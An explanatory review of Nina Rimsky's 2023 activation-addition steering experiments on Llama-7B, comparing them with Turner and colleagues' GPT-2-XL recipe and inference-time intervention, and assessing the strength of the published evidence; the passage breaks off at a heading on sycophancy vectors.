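# Nina Rimsky's activation-addition experiments on Llama-7B

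## Activation addition before the Llama-7B experiments

In July 2023 Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, posted a short set of experiments on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers share early work. Rimsky recorded some of the numbers that the language model Llama-7B computes while processing one text, added them to the model's computations while it continued a different text, and included nine of the resulting completions in the post. The post matters mainly because it led within months to contrastive activation addition, a way of steering a model's behaviour introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024).

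### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model such as Llama-7B or GPT-2 takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Llama-7B has 32 layers. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

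Each layer has an attention sublayer and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Each of these computes something from the vector that comes in and adds the result back to it. Every token position therefore carries a running sum through the layers, called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL it is 1,600 numbers wide. "Activations" are the numbers a model computes while processing a text. They change with every text, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training.

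Attention is the part that moves information between positions. From the residual stream at each position it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including *i*, and divides by the square root of the key's length. A function named softmax then turns these scores into positive weights *a* that sum to 1. The output is the average of the value vectors *v* under those weights:

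output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ*≤*ᵢ* *aᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*

If position 3 puts a weight of 0.8 on position 1 and 0.2 on position 2, its output is 0.8*v*₁ + 0.2*v*₂. Queries and keys determine these weights, and values contain the information being combined. Each layer has several "heads" that run this kind of computation in parallel. In GPT-2 and Llama, a position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so a change to the first few tokens can affect everything after them.

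### Turner and colleagues' recipe for GPT-2-XL

Rimsky started from activation addition, a method that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues describe in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). The team first published it in May 2023, with experiments on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. Other researchers had already steered models by adding vectors to their activations, but they had mostly found those vectors by gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search. Turner's team took theirs directly from an ordinary forward pass.

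The team illustrated the arithmetic with a toy version of the model in which each residual stream holds one number instead of 1,600. The aim is to push a continuation of "I love dogs" towards weddings. The first step is to run the model on the prompt " wedding" and stop just before layer 6. GPT-2's software puts a marker token in front of every prompt, so there are two positions, and their toy values form the steering vector, [−10, 36]. The next step is to run the model on "I love dogs", stop at the same place, add the steering vector to the first two positions, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

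| Position | "I love dogs" before layer 6 | Added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| "I" | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| "love" | 35 | none | 35 |
| "dogs" | 5 | none | 5 |

The user chooses the layer and a coefficient that scales the addition. With a coefficient of +2, the added numbers would be −20 and 72. The method aligns the two texts by token position rather than meaning, so the "wedding" activations are added at "I" only because both tokens are second in their texts.

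The position that produces the next token, "dogs", receives no addition. The change affects it only because attention in the later layers draws on the altered positions before it. This is useful because additions at the end of a prompt can break the grammar. When the team moved a wedding vector to the middle or the end of a longer prompt, the average number of wedding words per completion rose from 0.70 to 0.81 and 0.87, but the completions with the vector at the end were ungrammatical. With a stronger wedding vector on the last token of "I went up to my friend and said", the likeliest next tokens included "party", "ceremony" and "photographer", which fit after "wedding" but not after "said".

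The team usually recorded the activations for two prompts and subtracted one set from the other. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" before layer 6 with a coefficient of +5 changed a continuation of "I hate you because" from "you're a coward" to "you're a wonderful person". Adding "Love" alone, at +10, gave rather unloving completions. The subtraction is meant to leave mainly the contrast between the two words. The activations for "Love" also reflect things other than love, such as whatever the model computes for any short prompt, and subtracting the activations for "Hate" should remove much of this.

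The evidence that subtracting "Hate" works better than adding "Love" alone is weak. The two runs differ in strength as well as in the subtraction. Turner and colleagues later gave another failed "Love" example, but its settings were different again (layer 10, a coefficient of +3, and a blank space as the subtracted prompt). One reader compared the two versions blind, both at a strength of 5, and judged "Love" alone more loving in 15 trials and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving in 12. The two tied on coherence. The team replied that it had come to prefer pairs while testing other prompts early on, and that it had no experiment on hand to cite.

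### What failed, and how the team checked the rest

Adding activations from "Bush did 9/11 because", minus those from a blank space, led GPT-2-XL to write that Barack Obama was born "in a secret CIA prison". Adding activations from a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, minus those from one placing it in France, led the model to write that the tower's visitors went to the Vatican, though slight rewordings of the same pair worked much less well. The team showed the best of three completions in most of its examples and the best of thirty in its opening example, so a typical completion would look weaker.

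The team spent about an hour trying to find a vector that made the model speak French, without success. The pair "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced English text about an animal named "appelle". A reader later did better by summing 56 additions built from half-translated Wikipedia sentences. When the team tried that sum in GPT-2-XL at layer 20, the output switched to French fairly quickly. The French was incoherent, but GPT-2-XL may be unable to write coherent French even without steering. The team also failed to install a conditional rule that a special shriek should follow every mention of a goose. The output was garbled and showed no sign of the rule. The team reported that it could get the model to mention some of a steering vector's content whatever the prompt, but could not make the effect depend on the prompt.

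To test whether such completions depend on the vector's direction or whether any large disturbance would do something similar, Turner and colleagues added random vectors with the same norm (length) as their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. At a coefficient of +1, the random vectors had little visible effect. Scaled up to match the anger vector at +10, they did shift the output, though it stayed about as coherent as before. Across dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the next-token probabilities less than a random vector did, which suggests that its effect is more targeted. The team also found that at +10 the anger vector is nearly ten times as long as the activations it is added to, so it makes up around 90 per cent of the sum at those positions.

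The other main check used perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual words of a text higher probability. If steering merely damaged GPT-2-XL, its perplexity on ordinary text should rise. The team had GPT-4 write summaries of trends in the wedding and shipping industries, then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on their sentences with and without a "weddings" vector added before layer 16. They also tested typing the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead. The figures below are the perplexity with the vector or the typed word divided by the normal perplexity, so anything under 1 is an improvement.

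| | Vector added | Word typed in front |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Adding the vector and typing the word into the prompt both improved predictions of the wedding text, but only typing the word worsened predictions of the unrelated shipping text. This is decent evidence that activation addition does something other than add a word to the prompt. However, the vector left predictions of the shipping text unharmed only at suitable settings. It noticeably worsened them when added before layer 9, and at layer 16 it worsened them at coefficients above about +3. Several of the showcased completions used higher coefficients, and the team conceded that the steering behind some of them probably impaired the model's abilities.

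The team also tested where the useful content of a steering vector comes from. They took the raw token vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. The completions were hardly angrier than normal. The layers below the point of recording seem to produce most of the steering content, so the choice of layer matters.

The evidence that these results carry over to Llama is mixed. A reader who ported the code to Llama-7B found that the love and hate pair worked but the Rome and Paris pair did not. When Turner and colleagues repeated their experiments on Llama-13B, a larger model in the same family, the praise and love vectors worked, but the Eiffel Tower vector, the anger vector and a vector against talk of people getting hurt failed.

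### Rimsky's first trial, on FLAN-T5

Rimsky began working with activation addition in the summer of 2023, as part of a training programme for alignment researchers. *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5* describes the first experiments, which used a Google model with two stacks of layers. An encoder processes the input, and a decoder generates the output from the encoder's result. GPT-2 and Llama have only a decoder, which does both.

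Rimsky tested whether two concepts would combine sensibly when their activations were summed. Rimsky used two small models and first finetuned each (trained it further) on a narrow task, so that plain mistakes would not obscure the results. The 80-million-parameter model listed the ingredients of a dish, and the 250-million-parameter model described how someone would feel in a given situation. The procedure was simpler than the one used on GPT-2-XL because there was no second prompt to subtract. Rimsky ran the model on a "mixing input", recorded the output of one block, and added a multiple of it to the output of the same block during a run on the "base input". The addition happened once, at that block only.

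In the main example, the base input was a question about how someone would feel after winning a poetry competition, and the mixing input was the same question about breaking a leg. Rimsky added the activations after block 9 of the encoder's 12 blocks.

| Multiplier | Feelings in the model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | "elated, proud, and elated for their talent and hard work paying off" |
| 1 | pain and surprise, with "a sense of triumph for overcoming a challenging physical and mental challenge" |
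| 1.5 | "devastated, upset, and a bit scared" |
| 10 | "pain, shock, and determination to get back to the proper care" |

At a mixing weight of 0.1, the model's answer is identical to its answer with no mixing. The two ideas blend only at 1, where the answer is about overcoming hardship. By 1.5, the idea of triumph has disappeared from the answer. At 10, the mixing activations swamp the others, and the answer is close to the model's normal answer about a broken leg.

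Other pairs blended less cleanly. Mixing Mexican tacos with chicken pie at equal strength gave a passable hybrid of chicken, tortillas, lettuce and sour cream. Mixing a ham sandwich with a cheese sandwich gave bread, salad and condiments, but no ham or cheese. When Rimsky mixed creating a painting with falling off a horse at a multiplier of 1, the output described only the joy of the painting. A commenter asked how to tell real mixing from unrelated ideas set side by side. Rimsky replied that the concepts combined correctly "in some subjective sense", and suggested using larger models and scoring the outputs with GPT-4 to make the test more rigorous. Rimsky had also tried several blocks, and had the impression that later ones blended concepts better while earlier ones tended to produce odd juxtapositions.

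All of these results come from additions in the encoder. Additions in the decoder worked much worse and often led to grammatical errors. Rimsky suggested that because the encoder builds the representation of the input, an addition there comes early enough for the model to incorporate it, while an addition in the decoder disrupts a representation already in use. The post doesn't test this guess.

Another commenter pointed out that GPT-2-XL and GPT-4 are decoder-only models, which made the decoder the more relevant place to test. Rimsky agreed and expected decoder-only models to cope better because they do not depend on a separate encoder. She soon reported a first attempt on Llama-7B. The base prompt was "People who break their legs generally feel", which the model normally continued with pain in the lower leg. At block 12 of 32, Rimsky mixed in a sentence about people who win the lottery,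 this time adding only the attention layer's value vectors, and the continuation became "better after a few days". Rimsky called the results promising. The new continuation is more cheerful, but an unaltered model could easily write the same thing about a broken leg.

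## How the Llama-7B experiments added one prompt's activations to another

In the main Llama-7B experiments, Rimsky again added only value vectors, and only at one layer. The idea came from Dmitry Vaintrob, who worked with Rimsky on some of that summer's experiments.

One of the nine examples has the base prompt "My favourite food is" and the mixing prompt "I am vegan, I like animals, I like nature". The procedure has four steps:

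1. Run Llama-7B on the mixing prompt and record the value vectors at layer 20/32, the 20th of the model's 32 layers.
2. Multiply them by 10.
3. Run the model on the base prompt. At layer 20, let it compute its queries, keys and values as usual, then add the scaled vectors to the values.
4. Let the rest of the layer and the remaining 12 layers run normally, and pick the next token.

The steered model named a veggie burger. With a negative multiplier, step 3 subtracts the vectors instead of adding them.

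Rimsky used one mixing prompt at a time and didn't subtract a second prompt's activations, so the added vectors still contain the shared content that Turner and colleagues tried to remove by subtraction. Rimsky's code repository, *LM-exp*, lists the experiments as "pure act-adds from single forward passes".

| | Turner and colleagues | Rimsky |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2-XL, 48 layers | Llama-7B, 32 layers |
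| Site of the addition | Residual stream, just before a layer | Value vectors, inside a layer's attention |
| Source of the activations | Usually two prompts, one minus the other | One prompt |
| Layers in the main examples | 6 to 24 | 20 and 25 |
| Multipliers in the main examples | 1 to 15 | 10, −10 and 17 |
| Token positions | Usually the first few | Not stated |

### What the addition does inside the layer

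Rimsky gives the altered output of the attention layer as:

softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) (V + V_mixing)

Q, K and V hold the base prompt's queries, keys and values, with one row per token position. dₖ is the dimension of each key vector. The softmax term is the matrix of attention weights, and V_mixing holds the mixing prompt's scaled value vectors.

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms. The first is the weights times V, which is the layer's normal output. The second is the weights times V_mixing, which is an average of the mixing prompt's value vectors. For position *i*, with *m* for the scaled mixing vectors:

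output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼ* *vⱼ* + Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼ* *mⱼ*

The weights *a* are the same in both terms because they depend only on the base prompt's queries and keys, which the addition doesn't change. So the base prompt determines how much weight each mixing vector gets.

If every position receives the same vector *m*, the second term is *m* times the sum of the weights. The weights sum to 1, so all of *m* passes into the output, whatever the attention pattern. If only one position receives *m*, the output changes by *m* times that position's weight. The table below shows this for a toy layer whose values are the single numbers 1 and 3, with weights 0.2 and 0.8.

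| Added to the first value | Added to the second value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 4 | −1 | 2.6 |

In the last row, the two additions cancel out. This could happen to some extent with real prompts if different positions receive different vectors.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, derive the same result for a vector that reaches the values at every position. They have to ignore a normalisation step because they add their vector before it. Rimsky described the earlier lottery trial as adding to the output of the value projection, which produces the value vectors. That output comes after the normalisation, so the result doesn't require ignoring the step in that trial.

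In a real layer, each attention head has its own weights, so a vector added at one position can strongly affect one head's output and barely affect another's. An output matrix then combines the heads' outputs.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that adding a vector to the residual stream changes the queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once. Adding to the value vectors instead preserves the attention pattern, but only at the chosen layer. It still alters the residual stream that the same layer's MLP and all later layers receive, so the attention weights in those later layers can change.

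*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same arithmetic, but multiplies value vectors instead of adding to them. Doubling the value vector at one position has the same effect as doubling the attention weight on it. Changing the values is also faster than changing the weights, because modern attention software saves time by never storing the full table of weights, and a method that edits the weights loses this advantage.

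Sinii and colleagues found some direct evidence that value vectors can carry a steering effect. They trained steering vectors to improve models' accuracy on maths problems, then fed the vector for the second-to-last layer into separate parts of the last layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector kept over half of its benefit when it bypassed attention altogether. Feeding it into the value vectors of one particular head recovered the full benefit, while feeding it into any single head's queries or keys made little difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, no single head's queries, keys or values recovered the full benefit. These were trained vectors in newer models, so the results show only that Rimsky's choice of site is reasonable.

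### Which positions received the vectors

Rimsky doesn't say at which token positions she added the activations, or whether she kept adding them as the model generated new tokens, and the formula doesn't specify this either. The formula requires V and V_mixing to have the same number of rows, but the vegan sentence has more tokens than "My favourite food is". Rimsky must have cut the longer set of activations, padded the shorter one or reused a single vector.

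Rimsky mentioned that in the lottery trial at layer 12/32, taking the value vectors from a different token of the mixing prompt changed the continuation from "better after a few days" to "better when they are walking on crutches". This suggests that Rimsky recorded the vector at one token there and added it to the base prompt, perhaps at every position. The later experiments may have worked the same way, but Rimsky doesn't say so.

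The effect of a multiplier of 10 depends on which positions receive the vector. If every position receives the same vector, the layer's output changes by ten times that vector. If only one position receives it, and a head puts a weight of 0.05 on that position, the head's output changes by half the vector.

### The search for a layer and a multiplier

The lottery trial used a fairly early layer of the model and had a mild effect. Without steering, Llama-7B continued the lottery sentence with a claim that winners feel "blessed by God". The steered sentence about broken legs contained nothing about luck, money or religion.

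Rimsky began the later experiments by trial and error and, after some success, automated the search by making the addition "over all attention heads" and testing different scaling factors. Later layers with large multipliers worked best. At earlier layers, the addition either had a negligible effect or turned the output into nonsense. Eight of the nine published examples use layer 20/32, six of them with a multiplier of 10 and two with −10. The ninth uses layer 25/32 with a multiplier of 17.

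Rimsky published no scores from the search and didn't explain what counted as an effective setting. It is therefore unclear how much worse the neighbouring settings were, or whether one setting would suit most prompts.

Rimsky's seemingly large multipliers scale only a small part of what the model has computed. Before the attention in layer 20, Llama-7B's residual stream contains the original token vector plus the outputs of 19 attention sublayers and 19 MLPs. Rimsky's addition changes only the next term in this sum. In the GPT-2-XL recipe, the multiplier scales the difference between two whole residual streams, so a multiplier of 10 doesn't mean the same strength in both sets of experiments. Comparing the strengths would require the lengths of the added vectors, which Rimsky doesn't report.

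The size of the residual stream may also help explain why later layers tolerated large multipliers. Turner and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL's residual stream vector is much longer at layer 20 than in the first layers. If Llama-7B is similar, an addition of a given size would change the residual stream proportionally less in later layers than in early ones. This would fit the nonsense Rimsky got from early layers, though it wouldn't explain why some early additions did almost nothing.

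Finding a good multiplier requires some searching because the effect does not grow steadily. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) measured this for additions to the residual stream, using a second language model to rate how strongly the output expressed depression, joy or evil. As the strength increased, the probability of each concept changed little at first, then rose rapidly, then plateaued. A search over a few widely spaced multipliers can easily miss the rapid rise, where two ideas are most likely to blend. Rimsky's FLAN-T5 model had shown much the same pattern with the poetry competition and the broken leg.

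### Value vectors compared with whole layers

Rimsky also tried adding the full output of a layer, as in the FLAN-T5 experiments. Adding only the value vectors gave better and more intelligible results "in almost all cases". Rimsky gives no count of these cases and shows no completions from the full-output version.

Adding a layer's full output may have worked less well than adding value vectors because the full output is the whole residual stream, which includes the mixing prompt's original tokens and everything earlier layers have computed about them. At a multiplier of 10, this would largely overwhelm the base prompt. The value vectors contain only what one layer's attention passes between positions. But the full output might have done better at a smaller multiplier. Rimsky doesn't say which multipliers the comparison used, so the difference could partly come from the strength of the addition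 rather than where it was made.

Later work has mostly used the residual stream. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* calls it the most common choice in previous research and cites Rimsky's 2024 paper as one example. Dyah Adila argues in the blog post *pre MLP steering* (2026) that additions to the output of the full layer can best reproduce the effects of finetuning.

Adila also tested additions to the output of attention, close to where Rimsky made hers. For each layer, Adila took the difference between a finetuned model's activations and the original model's, added it to the original model, and measured how far its predictions on multiple-choice questions moved towards the finetuned model's. In a Llama model, the additions had an effect at many layers, especially the middle ones. In a Gemma model, from Google, they had almost no effect at any layer after the first, but additions made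 after the MLP did have an effect. The cause seems to lie inside Gemma's MLP, though Adila has not identified it.

Adila wanted to imitate finetuning, while Rimsky wanted readable text that mixed two ideas, so both findings can be right. But Rimsky's preference for attention may not apply to other model families.

### Predicting the layer on Llama-2-7B

Trying every layer is slow, and it doesn't explain why some layers work. In a follow-up, *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* (2023), Rimsky tried to predict the right layer from the model's intermediate activations. Llama-2-7B, the successor to Llama-7B, also has 32 layers, which the follow-up numbers from 0 to 31.

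Rimsky used a technique known as the logit lens. It applies the model's final step, the conversion to token probabilities, to vectors from the middle of the model, which shows the tokens they already favour. Rimsky decoded the output of each layer and also the separate outputs of its attention and MLP, before and after they joined the residual stream. For the last token of "The capital of Germany is", the results were:

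| Layer | Decoded tokens |
|---|---|
| First | "nt", as in "isn't" |
| 11 | Words for "city" in other languages |
| 14 | Relevant words in English |
| 19 | "Berlin" begins to appear |
| 20 to 24 | "Berlin" rises from under 1 per cent to 96 per cent |
| 24 to 31 | "Berlin" loses some probability to words such as "the" and "located" |

The relevant context first became visible in English at layer 14, where steering also worked. Adding activations from "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" at layer 13 made the model call the capital "the most popular city in the world". Adding them at layer 14 made it answer Paris. With the addition still in place, the model then also gave Paris as the capital of France and of the United States. Rimsky chose a scaling factor of 0.7 by experiment and used it throughout. Decoding the steered run showed "France" at layer 19, alongside "Germany" and "capital".

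A second test came closer to a real prediction. Rimsky saw that, for a sentence about how artificial intelligence will affect the world, the attention in layer 16 brought in words about jobs and employment. Rimsky guessed that adding a profession before this point would change the field the model named, which was normally healthcare. Additions at layer 14 fit this guess, with "bananas" leading to agriculture, "juggling, circus" to entertainment, "boxing, wrestling" to sports and "cooking, baking" to food. Rimsky shows no attempts at layers after 16, where the guess implies that the same additions should fail.

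Rimsky and Vaintrob also found that the attention output of layer 24 tends to represent countries, even when neither the prompt nor the likely answer involves one. For "Pineapples are a delicious fruit" it pointed to Hawaii, although the model's continuation was about cooking. Counting from 0, layer 24 is the 25th layer. The Llama-7B example that gave Paris as the capital of Germany used layer 25/32, so if that numbering starts from 1, the two layers are at the same depth. The match may be a coincidence, because the models are different.

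The Paris results can't show whether layer 14 or layer 25 is the better place to steer, because the two experiments use different models and add different things. A commenter on the follow-up quoted its code, and Rimsky confirmed that it adds a vector to the output of the attention module. The Llama-7B formula averages the mixing prompt's value vectors using the base prompt's attention weights. The follow-up averages them using the mixing prompt's own weights, then transforms the result with the output matrix before adding it, so the base prompt's weights at that layer don't affect how much is added.

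The multipliers, 17 and 0.7, differ by a factor of about 24. Depth could explain some of this difference. Llama-2-7B had almost finished computing its answer, Berlin, by layer 24, and if Llama-7B does so at a similar depth, an addition at layer 25 has to overturn a nearly complete answer. Rimsky didn't test both kinds of addition at both layers in the same model, so the experiments don't separate the effect of depth from the effect of the kind of addition.

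## Which completions changed as intended, and what they show

Rimsky presents the nine completions as examples of concepts mixing "in a logical manner" and says that a negative multiplier often moves the output in an "opposite" direction. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how well each completion supports these claims.

| Base prompt | Mixing prompt | Layer | Multiplier | Result | Verdict |
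|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My favourite food is | I am vegan, I like animals, I like nature | 20/32 | 10 | A veggie burger | Clear change |
| My favourite food is | I am a carnivore, I love meat | 20/32 | 10 | "a good old fashioned burger" | Possibly no change |
| The capital of Germany is | Baguettes, Cheese, Croissants | 25/32 | 17 | Paris | Clear change, muddled sentence |
| When I meet friends I generally | I am helpful, harmless and honest | 20/32 | 10 | Wants to know how they are doing | Fits, but ordinary |
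| When I meet friends I generally | I am helpful, harmless and honest | 20/32 | −10 | Not interested in their lives | Clear reversal |
| Climate change | Economic progress | 20/32 | 10 | A threat to food security, but an opportunity for farming | Weak |
| Climate change | Return to nature | 20/32 | 10 | The oceans are warming | Ambiguous |
| My favorite characters in movies are usually | I am an evil deceptive AI | 20/32 | 10 | The villains | Fits, but a common answer |
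| My favorite characters in movies are usually | I am an evil deceptive AI | 20/32 | −10 | Slightly odd, quirky characters | Not an opposite |

### The clearer changes

The vegan example is probably the best of the nine. Few people would expect a language model to name a veggie burger by default, and the mixing prompt doesn't mention burgers. The carnivore completion also names a burger and continues with "I love them", which suggests that Llama-7B may tend to name a burger without steering. If so, the vegan prompt produced a real blend (the usual answer without the meat), and the carnivore prompt changed nothing important. If Llama-7B normally names something else, such as pizza, both prompts changed the answer. Rimsky doesn't show the unsteered answer, so readers can't tell which is true.

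The two completions about meeting friends were generated with the same settings except for the sign of the multiplier. When the vectors are added, the speaker wants to know how friends are doing and what they are thinking. Subtracting them produces a speaker who doesn't ask what friends are doing and takes no interest in their jobs, marriages, children or health. The contrast is striking, but it is closer to a contrast between interest and indifference than between honesty and dishonesty. An unsteered model could easily write the positive completion too, so it's possible that only the subtraction had much effect.

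The missing baseline hardly matters for the German capital example, because Llama-7B would almost certainly answer Berlin, as Llama-2-7B did in Rimsky's follow-up. The mixing prompt lists French foods without naming France or Paris, so the added vectors must have carried an association with France. But the full completion, "The capital of Germany is Paris, but the capital of France is Paris", makes little sense and looks more like one answer replacing another than two ideas combining.

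### The weaker cases

Adding the vectors from the "evil deceptive AI" prompt produced a completion that favours villains because they are "so different from the heroes". This fits the word "evil", but the completion has nothing to do with deception or AI, and many people name villains as their favourite characters. Subtracting the same vectors produced a completion about characters who are "a little off" and "a little quirky", although heroes would have been a more natural opposite.

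One likely reason is that a single prompt doesn't define an opposite. With a pair of prompts, a negative multiplier has a clear meaning, because subtracting the activations for "Love" minus "Hate" is the same as adding "Hate" minus "Love". Subtracting the activations for "I am an evil deceptive AI" pushes the model away from everything those activations represent, which may include the first person, the topic of computers and the form of a short statement. The result could be heroes or something unrelated. Only two of the nine completions use a negative multiplier, and only one of those two gives a convincing opposite, so the published evidence for "often" is weak.

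The climate examples are harder to interpret. Mixing in "Economic progress" gave a sentence about a threat to food security that is also an opportunity for the agricultural sector to adapt. This sounds somewhat economic, but many ordinary reports on climate change contain similar sentences. Mixing in "Return to nature" gave what looks like the title and opening of an article on warming oceans, which are part of nature but also a standard topic in writing about climate change. Someone who saw the two completions without labels might match them to their prompts, but probably not with much confidence.

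### What the completions leave out

Rimsky includes unsteered completions for comparison, but gives no success rate, number of samples, random-vector comparison or scores. She also doesn't explain how she chose the nine examples. Because the search covered several layers and scaling factors, it probably produced many more completions than the nine in the post.

A large enough batch of completions will contain some good matches by chance. If an unsteered model names villains one time in ten, someone who generates 20 completions has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing villains at least once. The villain result might be much more reliable than this, but one completion can't show it.

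Rimsky's earlier write-up, *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*, is easier to check because its main table shows the model's normal answer to each prompt next to the mixed answers. In one failure, mixing spinach pasta with beef burritos at equal strength gave ground beef, sour cream and guacamole, but no pasta or spinach.

Rimsky said in a reply about FLAN-T5 that the judgement was subjective and that GPT-4 could score the mixing. Both points also apply to the Llama-7B completions, which Rimsky judged by reading them. The post includes no scores from GPT-4 or any other rater.

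A fair test of the Llama-7B method would include:

- **Unsteered completions** of the same base prompts, with the same sampling settings.
- **Many completions per prompt**, with a count of how many show the intended change.
- **New prompts**, tested only after fixing the layer and multiplier on other ones.
- **Random vectors** of the same length, and vectors from unrelated prompts. If adding the carnivore sentence to "Climate change" also led to talk of farming, the "Economic progress" result would mean little.
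- **The mixing prompt typed in front of the base prompt**, to see whether steering does anything that ordinary prompting doesn't.
- **Blind scoring** of both meaning and fluency.

Much of this was feasible in 2023. In *Activation Addition*, the preprint of their GPT-2-XL work, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added a "weddings" vector at different layers. They generated 200 completions for each layer and counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the steered completions contained such a word, compared with about 2 per cent of the unsteered ones. They also disclosed that they had left out one of their twelve demonstration vectors because its completions were unimpressive.

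### A scored test on the same model

A month before Rimsky's post, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had published a much more careful steering experiment on Llama-7B. They wanted the model to give more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on questions paired with true and false answers, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
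2. For each head, train a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. The best head reached 83.3 per cent accuracy on answers held back from training, while many others did no better than chance.
3. Choose the 48 most accurate heads. For each one, find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true answers.
4. As the model writes an answer, shift each chosen head's output in that direction at every new token.

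The shift is *ασθ*, where *θ* is the head's "truthful" direction, *σ* is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and *α* is a strength the user chooses.

Li and colleagues intervened close to where Rimsky did. If Rimsky added the same vector at every position, all of it passed into each head's output, so the two methods change Llama-7B at equivalent points. Rimsky took the vectors from one sentence and added them at a single layer, apparently to all of its heads. Li and colleagues derived theirs from thousands of labelled answers and changed only selected heads.

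The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". Two finetuned GPT-3 models graded the answers. The researchers also graded answers without knowing which came from the steered model, and found that the GPT-3 models slightly overestimated truthfulness.

| Direction added to the selected heads | Strength (*α*) | Score |
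|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% |
| Direction learned by the classifier | 15 | 34.8% |
| Average for true answers minus average for false ones | 20 | 42.3% |

Li and colleagues searched for the best strength separately for each direction, including the random one. The random direction therefore had the same chance to benefit from a lucky setting, but it gained less than one point. The difference in averages gained almost 12 points, so most of that gain must come from the direction itself.

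They compared steering with ordinary prompting in a separate test where each method could use only 5 per cent of the questions. Steering scored 43.5 per cent, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5 per cent, and using both scored 51.4 per cent. Steering also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text. The gains from steering were larger on Alpaca, a version of Llama-7B finetuned to follow instructions, whose score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

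The truthful directions had some effect beyond TruthfulQA. Without further tuning, they raised Llama-7B's accuracy from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on a multiple-choice test built from real Google queries, and from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

These results are good evidence that adding vectors inside Llama-7B's attention can change the model's behaviour as intended. They don't show that vectors from a single sentence can do so, which is what Rimsky's completions would need to show.

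### Activation addition on other Llama models

*Activation Addition* reports in its abstract that the method replicated on Llama-13B. This somewhat overstates the result, since only two of the five vectors in the published table worked.

| Vector | Layer | Coefficient | Llama-13B's steered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt" | 6 | 15 | Compliments in place of an insult |
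| "Love" minus "Hate" | 6 | 5 | "you are the best person in my life" |
| "Anger" minus "Calm" | 20 | 10 | "a very lucky person" |
| Eiffel Tower in Rome minus in France | 24 | 10 | The tower is still in Paris |
| Never talking about people getting hurt minus talking about it | 15 | 4 | A rock still hits the child |

Turner and colleagues used the same layers and coefficients as for GPT-2-XL. The table shows the best of three samples, but they note that the outputs come from their first and only run on Llama-13B, so they didn't search for settings that suited the new model. Some of the three failures might disappear with a different layer or coefficient. Rimsky did search for settings on Llama-7B, which makes successes more likely but also makes it easier to pick out lucky ones.

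Later versions of the preprint add scored tests on Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024. Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector reduced the toxicity of its output by 5 per cent, a statistically significant drop, with very little loss of fluency or relevance. The same vector raised the success rate for turning negative text positive by 25 percentage points, but reduced fluency and relevance more. These results are better evidence that activation addition works on Llama models, at least for broad changes of tone.

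### In what sense the experiments are a replication

Rimsky had already found concept mixing in FLAN-T5, and says the aim of these experiments was to see whether it would hold up in a larger, decoder-only model. Rimsky concludes that it does. The veggie burger completion supports this conclusion fairly well, but the answer naming Paris as Germany's capital supports it less, because it replaces one capital with another instead of mixing concepts.

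Rimsky's post tests the same general idea as Turner and colleagues' work, but it is only a loose replication because Rimsky changed the model and several parts of the method at once. If the experiments had failed, any of these changes could have been the reason, so the failure would have been little evidence about the original method. The reader who ported the GPT-2-XL code to Llama-7B came closer to a direct replication, and had one success and one failure.

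In the paper that introduced contrastive activation addition, Rimsky and colleagues write that activation addition "was only tested on GPT-2-XL", although Turner is a co-author. This omits Rimsky's own post, which is defensible because the method was different. It's harder to justify omitting the Llama-13B runs, but they may have been a late addition to the activation addition preprint. One version reports them in its abstract but still lists the study of "other models" as future work in its conclusion. Rimsky and colleagues may have been describing an earlier version without them.

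## From single mixing prompts to averaged contrast pairs

Rimsky ended the Llama-7B post by wishing for reliable ways to make steering vectors for a purpose such as honesty. A single mixing prompt also adds unrelated content, which Turner and colleagues had tried to remove by subtracting the activations of a second prompt. Within weeks of the post, Rimsky was averaging thousands of such differences.

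### Sycophancy vectors

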